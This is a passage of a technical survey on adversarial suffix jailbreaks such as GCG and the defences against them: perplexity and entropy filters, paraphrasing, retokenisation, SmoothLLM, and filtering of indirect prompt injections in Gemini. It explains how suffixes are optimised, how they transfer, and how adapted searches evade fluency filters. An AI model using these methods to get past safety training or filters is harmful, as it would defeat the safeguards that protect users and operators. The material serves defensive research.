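# Defences against adversarial suffix attacks, and what they change in the results of attack studies

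## What is an adversarial suffix attack, and what does its success rate measure?

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request so that a language model answers it instead of refusing. The string usually makes little sense to a human reader. Suffix attacks are a type of jailbreak, which is any input that gets a model past its safety training. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and reported high success rates against several open models and some commercial ones. Attack studies of this kind mostly test a model by itself, but a public chatbot may also have filters and other safeguards. A published success rate can therefore differ considerably from the risk to a working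 service.

### Refusal and the first words of an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token, written $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole run of $H$ tokens is the product of the single steps:

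$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

A model that has only learned to predict text will often continue a harmful request with a harmful answer. Developers therefore add safety training, which uses example answers and human preferences to teach the model to decline such requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the safety-trained chat version gave none.

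Most of that difference lay in the first few tokens of the answer. The chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When the researchers forced the base model, which had no safety training, to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they forced safety-trained models to start with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues also showed that a different kind of training can extend refusal behaviour beyond the first few tokens, so the weakness comes from how developers trained those models, and later models need not have it.

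### The search for a suffix

GCG takes aim at the opening. An attacker could instead search for a suffix that makes one particular harmful answer likely, but Zou and colleagues gave two reasons against it. Many different answers would serve the attacker equally well, and a target that belongs to a single request cannot produce a suffix for many requests. They chose as target a short opening in which the model agrees and repeats the request, and left the rest of the answer open. If $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ stands for that opening, the search tries to minimise the loss

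$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

by changing only those tokens of the prompt that make up the suffix. A lower loss means that agreement is more probable. The repetition of the request matters because a bare word of agreement would be too easy a target: the search might find a suffix that replaces the harmful request with a harmless one, to which the model would happily agree.

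A search program can brighten a pixel slightly, but tokens are discrete, so it can only swap one for another. Testing every possible swap at every position would take far too long, so GCG uses gradients to estimate how each swap would change the loss, and shortlists replacements for every position in the suffix. It then draws a random sample from the shortlist, runs the model on each candidate to find its actual loss, keeps the best, and repeats the process. An older method, AutoPrompt, chose one position before each round and tested replacements only there. That small difference had a large effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where a single AutoPrompt suffix worked on 35% of new requests and a single GCG suffix worked on 84%.

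The search rewards an agreeable opening, and nothing in the loss measures harm. A model can still agree and then refuse in the next sentence. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) recorded this outcome as a separate class of failed attack.

Part of a suffix's effect can be measured inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers average these over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones to get what they call the refusal direction. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports a test of the refusal signal, meaning how strongly the activations express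 this direction, on 128 harmful instructions in Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small open model. The signal was strong for the plain instructions and stayed strong when the experimenters appended random text. With an adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level of harmless requests. The test covered only one suffix on one model, but larger studies have since found similar results.

### Access and transfer

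GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients, so the attacker must have white-box access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. Customers of a commercial chatbot have only black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read the answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds a suffix on an open-weight model and then tries it on a closed one, hoping that both models respond to it in the same way.

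An attacker can make a suffix for a single request, or make a universal suffix by adding up the losses over many requests. Zou and colleagues also added losses from several models to improve transfer to other models. A suffix made for one request can also work on others. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 such suffixes on Gemma2-2B, an open model from Google, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

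*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study so far of how suffixes transfer to requests and models they were not made for. The study used 10,000 GCG suffixes generated on each of four open models. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in transfer. Requests that triggered only a weak refusal signal were easier to attack, and the suffixes that transferred best pushed the activations furthest from the refusal direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2. A transfer rate therefore depends on the source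 model, the target model, the set of requests and chance variation in the search.

### The 2023 results

Attack studies summarise their findings as an attack success rate (ASR). For $n$ harmful requests,

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides that the attack obtained a harmful answer to request $i$, and 0 if not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that the name misleads, because the figure is the share of the attacker's goals that the attack met and not the share of attempts that worked. More attempts per request, or a more lenient judge, will raise it.

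Zou and colleagues first attacked two open models with white-box access, searching for a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful instructions from their AdvBench benchmark. The ASR was 99% for Vicuna-7B and 56% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then used 25 instructions to make one universal suffix per model and tested it on 100 others, where it succeeded on 98% for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. The shared suffix therefore worked better on Llama 2 than suffixes made for individual instructions. The 56% reflects only what one search procedure found in its allotted time, and it understates how vulnerable the model was.

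For the transfer attack they made suffixes on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another family of open models, and sent them to commercial models with 388 harmful instructions. These were their results, as ASR in per cent:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix, made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
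| Several suffixes tried, any success counts | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

People tend to repeat the figures in the bottom row. For GPT-3.5, that figure is nearly twice the rate for the single suffix above it. The scoring in the PaLM-2 column is even more lenient, since the researchers checked eight of that model's answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful.

All these models are now old, and later measurements have not fully confirmed the numbers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on the same two open models with 50 AdvBench requests and a shorter search. When they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the ASR was 90% for Vicuna-7B and 34% for Llama 2-7B. With a stricter judge, it fell to 34% and 18%. They were not trying to replicate the 2023 experiment, so the difference from its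 results does not prove that it contained an error.

Newer open models have had less attention. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) at the company Hydrox AI ran GCG directly on three. With GPT-4o as judge, the ASR on AdvBench was 62.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They attribute the decline to increasing model size. Size may be the cause, but the models also come from three developers with different training methods. The team also kept the search small to save computing time, and a longer search might have succeeded more often against the largest model.

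### The model alone and the whole system

Zou and colleagues considered several reasons why Claude 2's 2.1% stands out in the 2023 table. Newer models might be more robust. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's output might have inflated the results for OpenAI's models, since attacks tend to transfer well between models related in this way. Anthropic's chat interface also appeared to run a content filter on the text before Claude received it, and for many prompts Claude produced nothing. The API, through which other software uses the same model, had no such filter. The paper contains no measurement that separates these causes.

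Zou and colleagues did not expect filters of this sort to remain effective. Researchers in computer vision had long tried to protect image classifiers with detectors for manipulated images, which they said had "universally failed". They cited a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini, a GCG co-author, and David Wagner got past ten such detectors. The reasoning is that a detector only adds a condition to the attacker's search. The attacker must now find an input that both passes the detector and misleads the model, a task they called "equally easy".

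This prediction assumes that the lesson from images carries over to text, although the same paper explains at length that searching over discrete tokens is much harder than searching over pixels. It also assumes that the attacker can test candidates against the filter, or at least learn enough about it to build a substitute. One of the paper's examples gives the prediction some support, because a manual workaround did seem to get past the filter. But the paper includes no systematic test of an attack designed against a filter, which researchers now call an adaptive attack.

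The episode makes it necessary to keep two quantities apart. The undefended ASR is the rate for the model alone, with its safety training but with no added safeguard. The system ASR is the share of harmful requests for which a harmful answer reaches the user after every safeguard has acted. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, complained that earlier evaluations had looked only at models, and argued that an attack on a deployed service should count as a success only if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter and the answer is in fact harmful. With $a_i=1$ when the prompt gets through and $b_i=1$ when the answer gets through (and 0 otherwise), this gives

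$$\text{system ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,b_i\,h_i$$

For a fixed set of prompts and answers, a filter that can only block cannot raise the system ASR above the undefended ASR. How much the filter lowers it can't be calculated from the attack's success rate and the filter's block rate alone. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 requests and a filter stops 80 of the 100 prompts. The system ASR is 20% if the 20 prompts that get through are all among the successes, and zero if they are all among the failures. Finding the actual figure requires running the attack and the filter together. The formula also assumes that the safeguard leaves the prompt unchanged. A defence that rewrites the prompt changes what the model reads, so $h_i$ has to come from a new run.

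An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately can leave every external filter off, so the defended and undefended success rates are the same for that attacker. For a hosted service the two rates can differ widely, and most published figures are for undefended models. Whether such a figure overstates or understates the danger to a real system depends on which safeguards the system has and how well they withstand an attacker who knows about them.

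### Where defences act

Surveys classify the defences slightly differently. Xin and colleagues separate changes to the model from measures around it. Two "systematization of knowledge" (SoK) papers, a type of review in computer security, use finer schemes. *SoK* (2026) sorts defences by stage of deployment, while *SoK* (2025) also has a class for methods that inspect the model's internal state. For suffix attacks, it is enough to classify each defence by where it acts between the request and the answer.

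Some defences work on the prompt. An input filter can check for harmful content or for text too improbable to be ordinary language. GCG often produces such improbable text. Other methods rewrite or scramble the prompt to try to break the suffix, or add safety instructions to the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's message.

Other defences change the model's weights through further training, either on refusals or on the attacks themselves. Zou and colleagues suggested training against GCG as the natural next step. A retrained model needs no extra program when it is used, whereas *SoK* notes that defences without retraining often need several runs of the model or a second model for each query.

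A smaller group of defences relies on internal signals such as the refusal direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the effect of GCG suffixes to their influence on the last few tokens before the answer, which are fixed markers that the chat format inserts after the user's text. Cutting that influence made the attacks fail consistently, and a milder version, meant as a practical defence, at least halved the ASR with little loss of usefulness. This kind of defence needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model only through an API cannot add it.

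Finally, a defence can act on the model's answer. An output filter checks the answer and blocks or revises it before the user sees it. The filter can assess harmful content directly, whatever string produced it, but only after the model has complied.

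## Can a suffix be recognised by its improbable wording?

GCG's search does not reward readable text, so its suffixes usually look like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. A perplexity filter detects them solely by how improbable the wording is, regardless of the subject of the request. A language model can compute this probability in a single pass over the prompt.

### Perplexity and a threshold

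For a prompt $x$ of $t$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average $-\log p$ over a text's tokens, where $p$ is the probability a language model gives each token. Improbable tokens have a larger $-\log p$, so they raise the perplexity. A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. The simplest filter blocks every prompt whose perplexity exceeds a fixed threshold.

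Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured the perplexity of prompts with GPT-2, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2019. They ran GCG on Vicuna-7B and collected 1,407 prompts for 67 harmful requests. They compared these with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from chat logs, reading tests, instruction sets and code searches. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The lowest-scoring ones still contained the search's starting text, and the researchers did not count them as real attacks. All the other GCG prompts scored above 200.

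A threshold alone still made many mistakes, because some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, whereas a GCG prompt contains a full request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on two features, the perplexity and the number of tokens. They scored both methods with

$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

where the recall $R$ is the share of attacks that the filter flags, and the precision $P$ is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. This measure gives more weight to recall. The best single threshold, about 1,000, reached 87.2%, and the classifier reached 94.2%. In the test set the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts and none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand.

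These scores imply almost no false alarms among the roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts in the test set. But the training and test prompts came from the same collections, and all the GCG prompts came from one program at its default settings, so a real service should expect worse results. Alon and Kamfonas also counted a prompt as an attack whether or not it would have worked on any model, so their detection rate does not measure how much the detector would reduce ASR.

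### Why filters use windows

An average over the whole prompt can hide a suffix. Suppose a prompt has 200 ordinary tokens with a mean negative log-probability of 3, followed by 20 suffix tokens with a mean of 9. (The numbers are invented.) The whole prompt then has a perplexity of

$$\exp\left(\frac{200\cdot 3+20\cdot 9}{220}\right)\approx 35$$

Without the suffix, the prompt's perplexity would be $e^{3}\approx 20$. Harmless prompts can easily differ from one another by more than the suffix adds, so no threshold on the whole prompt's perplexity would separate this attack from ordinary traffic. A window that covers only the suffix has a perplexity of $e^{9}\approx 8{,}100$, which stands out clearly.

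A suffix raises the perplexity of the whole prompt more when the request is short. After only 20 ordinary tokens, the same suffix would bring it to $e^{6}\approx 400$. The requests in AdvBench are about a sentence long, so tests that use them show a whole-prompt filter at its best.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) compared a whole-prompt perplexity filter with a windowed one in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They computed perplexity with the protected model and set the threshold at the highest value among the plain AdvBench requests. A harmful request without a suffix therefore always passed the filter, and the model had to refuse it. The windowed filter split the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and blocked it if any chunk exceeded a threshold set in the same way. On five open models with six or seven billion parameters, at most 1%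 of GCG prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed one. Without a filter, GCG had succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna and 96% of requests to Guanaco.

The best window size depends on the attack and the model. A window much longer than the suffix dilutes the suffix's score with ordinary text, as in the example above, while a very short one can flag a single odd word. Jain and colleagues found that ten tokens worked best on average over the suffix lengths they tried, and in later tests the best size has ranged from one token to twenty. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores every token separately, so that a filter can mark the suspicious part of a prompt.

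### Harmless text with high perplexity

To measure false alarms, Jain and colleagues ran both filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for testing chatbots. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter does worse partly because it uses the highest score in the prompt, so every additional window is another chance to cross the threshold. The rates also varied with the model that computed the probabilities. The windowed filter flagged about 2.5% with ChatGLM and 16% with Guanaco.

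Such rates are a serious problem for a service with few attackers. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter that flags 6.3% of harmless prompts will stop about 63 of them for every attack it catches. Jain and colleagues considered this too many false alarms to justify blocking prompts outright. They suggested that a service could instead pass flagged prompts to another defence, such as paraphrasing, or use the flags to help identify malicious users.

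Some kinds of text cause more false alarms than others. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexities in short phrases, especially those with programming code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from other languages. Code and formulas often contain arbitrary choices. A variable, for example, could have hundreds of equally sensible names, so any one of them is improbable. A web address or a serial number is hard to predict for the same reason.

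With languages, the problem usually comes from the training data. A model trained on little Finnish estimates the probabilities of normal Finnish sentences poorly. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which studied the use of perplexity to detect machine-written text, found that GPT-2 performed worse on multilingual text than a more broadly trained model, and attributed this to GPT-2's heavy reliance on English. A filter with a better multilingual model should make fewer such errors, but its operator would still have to check the false positive rate for each language.

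A single typing error can push a short text's perplexity above a filter's threshold. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a GPT-2 perplexity of about 137. Doubling the last letter raises it to about 1,045, just above the best threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found. One improbable token has a large effect on the average in such a short text, which is why prompt length was such a useful second feature.

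### When the search must also keep perplexity low

All these detection rates come from static attacks, in which nobody had tried to make the suffixes less conspicuous. Zou and colleagues had predicted that a filter would add little difficulty for an attacker who knew about it. Jain and colleagues tested a version of that prediction by changing the loss in GCG's search to reward low perplexity as well as an affirmative answer, and they varied the weight between the two.

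The search had trouble finding suffixes that both succeeded as attacks and had low perplexity. As the weight on perplexity rose, the attack success rate soon fell below the rate for harmful requests with no suffix. At the highest weight at which the attack still worked, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Jain and colleagues would have expected an attack on an image classifier to meet both goals quickly.

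Changing the suffix length helped the attacker. In the most favourable case, the average ASR was 52%, and 32% of the prompts passed the windowed filter. If both figures describe the same prompts, the system ASR could be anywhere from zero to 32%.

The experiment therefore counts against Zou and colleagues' claim that evasion would be "equally easy", at least for the search methods of 2023. It is weaker evidence about later methods. The researchers limited their conclusion to the optimisers then available, and they gave the attack the same computing budget as in the original GCG study. Their windowed filter was also strict enough to flag almost one in eleven harmless prompts.

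### Comparing different attacks on one scale

Besides filtering prompts, perplexity can help researchers compare attacks. Success rates alone are hard to compare because attack methods differ greatly in how natural their prompts look and how much computing they need. An attack that often succeeds with gibberish may be useless against a service with a simple filter. A researcher could require every attack to stay below some perplexity, but a prompt's perplexity depends on the language model that computes it. If each target model is used to score the prompts aimed at it, the same limit means something different for every target.

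*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes a common yardstick. In security research, a threat model states what an attacker can do. Here the attacker must produce a prompt that passes one fixed fluency filter, and the researchers count the total computing operations that each attack uses. The filter replaces the neural network with a bigram model, which is little more than a table of how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large body of text. If $C$ stands for a count in that text, the probability of a token after its predecessor is roughly

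$$p(x_i\mid x_{i-1})=\frac{C(x_{i-1}\,x_i)}{C(x_{i-1})}$$

Models of this type normally include a small correction for pairs that never occur, which would otherwise have a probability of zero.

The researchers counted token pairs in one trillion tokens of text and computed perplexity over windows of eight tokens. They set the threshold at 38,276, which lets 99.9% of natural text pass. This threshold can't be compared with one for GPT-2, because a table of pairs uses far less context and predicts text much less accurately. The table's advantage is that a prompt gets the same score whichever model it targets. Anyone can also look up the exact pair that caused a high score, which is much harder to do with a neural network.

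The researchers ran GCG and a method called PRS, which combines a hand-written prompt with a random search for a suffix. They tested both in their original form and in versions adapted to the filter. These are the average success rates over the target models:

| Attack | No filter | Original attack, with filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| PRS | 89% | about 0% | 82% |

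When the attacker took the filter into account, the filter lowered the success rate by only four percentage points for GCG and seven for PRS, so the middle column alone overstates its protection. For a service with this filter, the undefended ASR would greatly overstate the danger from old suffixes copied from the internet, but it would be roughly accurate for an attacker who could run the adapted search against the same model.

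This looks different from the 2023 result, in which most of the adapted suffixes still failed the windowed filter. But the two filters had very different settings. The bigram filter blocks only about 0.1% of natural text, while the windowed filter that Jain and colleagues tested flagged 8.9% of ordinary prompts. A bigram model also scores each token using only the one before it, so a string of common pairs can pass even when the whole makes no sense. Neither experiment produced a filter that both resisted adapted attacks and let nearly all harmless prompts through.

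### Unreadable and readable attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind tested perplexity filtering against a related attack, indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will retrieve, such as an email, and the user who asks for a summary doesn't know they are there. The aim may be to make the model forward private information rather than produce harmful text. Filtering is easier here than with a jailbreak in one respect, because the filter can examine the retrieved email separately from the user's own words.

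*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on Gemini 1.5, a model that Google has since replaced. One of the attack methods, Beam Search, produces unreadable strings much like GCG's. The filter detected 75% of these attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false positives on a set of harmless emails, and 68% on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro with 1% false positives. It detected 90% of the attacks developed on the open model Gemma 2 and transferred to Gemini 1.5 Pro, with about 0.6% false positives. A window of 20 tokens gave the best balance between missed attacks and false positives.

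Shi and colleagues reported that the filter performed poorly against Actor Critic, a method that produces readable instructions, though they gave no figure. This is expected because perplexity measures only how improbable the wording is, and an instruction to forward an email can be ordinary English even when the sender had no right to give it. Alon and Kamfonas had found the same limit with hand-written jailbreaks.

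The low false positive rates apply only to emails. Shi and colleagues warned that one threshold and one window size might not suit every topic, and that code, web addresses and mathematics could again cause many false alarms. The attacks were static, so the detection rates do not measure how well the filter would detect suffixes from a search designed to pass it. The filter adds little computation, however, because a model that reads the email computes the necessary probabilities anyway.

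### Sustained changes in entropy

Newer suffix attacks often try to produce fluent text from the start. AutoDAN builds a suffix word by word and balances its effect against its readability, and AdvPrompter trains a second language model to write suffixes. Such methods can lower an attack's perplexity to the range of normal prompts. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) looked for a weaker signal that lasts over many tokens.

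Their detector uses the entropy of the model's prediction at each position $t$:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<t})\log p(v\mid x_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Perplexity depends on which token came next, whereas entropy measures how uncertain the prediction was before that token appeared. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the entropy is $\log 100\approx 4.6$, whichever of them comes next. If nearly all the probability is on one token, the entropy is close to zero, even if a different and very surprising token comes next.

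The detector first computes the entropies in the system prompt, which is the same for every user of a service. It takes their median as the normal level $\mu$ and derives a typical spread $\sigma$ from their distances to the median. For each token in the user's prompt, it then updates a running total:

$$W_t=\max\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+\frac{H_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right),\qquad W_0=0$$

The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. This procedure, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), comes from a 1954 paper on industrial inspection. It largely ignores short spikes and adds up small deviations that persist. Suppose the threshold is 20. A single token 5 spreads above normal, followed by two tokens 3 spreads below, takes the total to 5, then 2, then 0. Thirty tokens, each only 0.8 spreads above normal, take it to 24 and trigger the alarm.

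The main test used 1,012 attacks from five families, including 200 made with GCG, and 1,012 harmless prompts, half of them from a multilingual set of questions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the harmless prompts to have the same spread of perplexities as the fluent attacks, so a whole-prompt perplexity filter could do no better than chance. They ran the test on six open models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families, all released in 2023 or 2024.

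The main measure of success was the F1 score, which, unlike the F2 score above, gives precision and recall equal weight. A detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.67 on this test. The entropy detector scored between 0.77 and 0.85, depending on the model, and the best windowed perplexity filter between 0.74 and 0.83. The entropy detector's lead was largest on Llama-2-7B, at 0.82 against 0.74, and it had no lead on Vicuna-7B. Its scores also varied between parts of the data, with standard deviations from 0.04 to 0.11, so the smaller leads are weak evidence that it works better.

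The improvement came from adding up evidence along the prompt, not from entropy itself. When the researchers replaced entropy with ordinary negative log-probabilities in the same running total on Llama-2-7B, the score rose from 0.82 to 0.87. They kept entropy because it let them take the normal level from the system prompt. The running total also helps to locate the suffix. On Llama-2-7B, the detector never raised an alarm before the suffix began, while windowed filters often did.

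A smaller test on the same model gives actual error rates. It used 724 attacks and just under 800 harmless prompts at a time, and the researchers made the harmless prompts progressively less probable:

| Perplexity of harmless prompts, relative to fluent attacks | Entropy detector: attacks caught | Entropy detector: harmless prompts flagged | Windowed filter: attacks caught | Windowed filter: harmless prompts flagged |
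|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | 84% | 29% | 82% | 37% |
| Twice as high | 83% | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Three times as high | 84% | 18% | 100% | 99% |

The windowed filter became useless when harmless prompts were the less probable ones, while the entropy detector still worked. However, the researchers chose a new threshold for each row, which a service with changing traffic could not easily do. A false positive rate of 18% to 29% is far too high for a filter that blocks prompts by itself. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms.

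Performance on unfamiliar attacks is harder to judge. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one attack family and then tested on that family, the average F1 score was between 0.45 and 0.49. Much of the drop may come from the smaller number of attacks in each test. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and flags 25% of harmless prompts scores 0.78 on 1,012 of each, but only 0.52 if the number of attacks falls to 200. The windowed filter is a more informative comparison. It scored between 0.47 and 0.51 under the same conditions, so the new detector no longer had an advantage.

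The researchers propose using the detector as a first stage to select which prompts go on to Llama Guard, a slower safety classifier from Meta. In a simulated stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard and 34% of the calls to the second, with almost no change in F1. However, plain harmful requests have about the same entropy as harmless ones, so many of them would skip the classifier, leaving the model's own refusal as the only protection. The simulation did not measure this effect because all its attacks had suffixes.

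The method needs the probability of every possible next token, so a company that receives only text from another provider's model cannot use it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it only on suffixes at the end of the user's prompt, not on hidden instructions in retrieved documents. Some of the GCG suffixes in their test had been optimised to get past Llama Guard, but none had been optimised against the entropy detector. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might search for suffixes that keep the entropy steady, but did not measure how well this would work.

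## Can changing the prompt disable the suffix?

A perplexity filter blocks or passes a prompt without changing it. Other defences alter the prompt before the model processes it, or examine altered versions of it. Most of them exploit a weakness of GCG, which optimises one exact sequence of tokens that may stop working if part of it changes. The harmful request usually remains in the altered prompt, so the model still has to refuse it.

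### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase every prompt and passed only the paraphrase to the protected model. They hoped that ChatGPT would keep the meaning of the request and drop the suffix, which has no meaning to keep. These were the success rates on three open models:

| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
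| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could do little for Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix, leaving few refusals to restore. Alpaca's rate fell slightly below 95% because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes recognised a harmful request and did not paraphrase it. An attack on a system like this therefore has to get past the safety training of both the paraphrasing model and the target model.

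Paraphrasing prompts also gives harmless users worse answers. Scores on AlpacaEval fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may come from cases where ChatGPT answered the instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The experiment also limited paraphrases to 100 tokens, too few for a prompt that contains a long document or a program. Jain and colleagues suspected that the loss would be larger for prompts that teach the model a task through worked examples.

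The paraphraser is a language model, so an attacker can search for text that controls its output. Jain and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser and full access to its weights. They found an input that made it reproduce all ten tokens of a chosen adversarial string, which the protected model would have received unchanged. They gave no success rate for the complete attack, and they expected it to be much harder for an attacker who did not know the paraphraser or its instructions.

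### Retokenisation

A milder defence keeps the text and changes only how the program divides it into tokens. Many tokenisers start with single characters and merge frequent neighbours into longer pieces. If the program skips some merges, a word such as "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing" instead of as one token. A suffix that depends on a particular sequence of tokens could then fail, but the model should still understand ordinary words because its training text contains many misspelt and broken ones.

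Jain and colleagues randomly skipped some of the tokenizer's merges and found that skipping 40% worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, a much smaller drop than with paraphrasing. On Falcon-7B, the ASR rose from 70% to 78%. An attack they adapted to the defence did no better than the original, with an ASR of 11% on Vicuna and 50% on Guanaco.

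Retokenisation also weakened refusals. Without any suffix, Vicuna complied with 6% of harmful requests when they were tokenised normally and 11% when they were retokenised. Jain and colleagues concluded that safety training on normally tokenised text does not fully carry over to unusual tokenisations, and suggested including these in the training. With retokenisation, Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's fell from 53.2% to 48.9%.

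### SmoothLLM

One random alteration may miss the part of the suffix that matters. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, made several altered copies of each prompt and combined the results. They adapted the idea from randomised smoothing, a technique that protects image classifiers by averaging their decisions over many noisy copies of a picture. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and change $q$ per cent of the characters in each copy at random.
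2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge mark each answer as compliance or refusal.
4. If more than half of the answers comply, return one of those at random. Otherwise return one of the refusals.

The changes can replace scattered characters, insert new ones or overwrite a continuous block. They can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defence does not detect where a suffix begins or whether there is one.

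The service can return an answer that the judge has marked as compliance because that mark does not mean the answer is harmful. In the GCG experiments, the judge only checked for stock refusal phrases, so a helpful answer to a harmless question received the same mark as a harmful answer. If the judge could reliably detect harm, the service could block every harmful answer directly and would not need a vote.

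Robey and colleagues reported that changing 10% of a GCG suffix's characters could reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to below 1%. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna-13B and about half of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it replaced characters at scattered positions in more than six copies of the prompt. With only two copies and 10% of the characters changed, the rates were 13.9% for Vicuna and 3.1% for Llama 2.

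Robey and colleagues plotted the best of many combinations of $N$ and $q$ in their main chart, so a service that must choose its settings in advance may do somewhat worse. The keyword judge, however, made the defence look worse than it was in some results. When many characters had changed, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the judge counted this as a successful attack.

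SmoothLLM was less effective against readable attacks, because a few wrong letters do not hide the meaning of a persuasive story. It lowered the success rate of PAIR, a method in which a second language model writes and revises persuasive prompts, from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

### When a vote helps

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the attack fails on a single altered copy. If the copies are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the probability that the defence succeeds is

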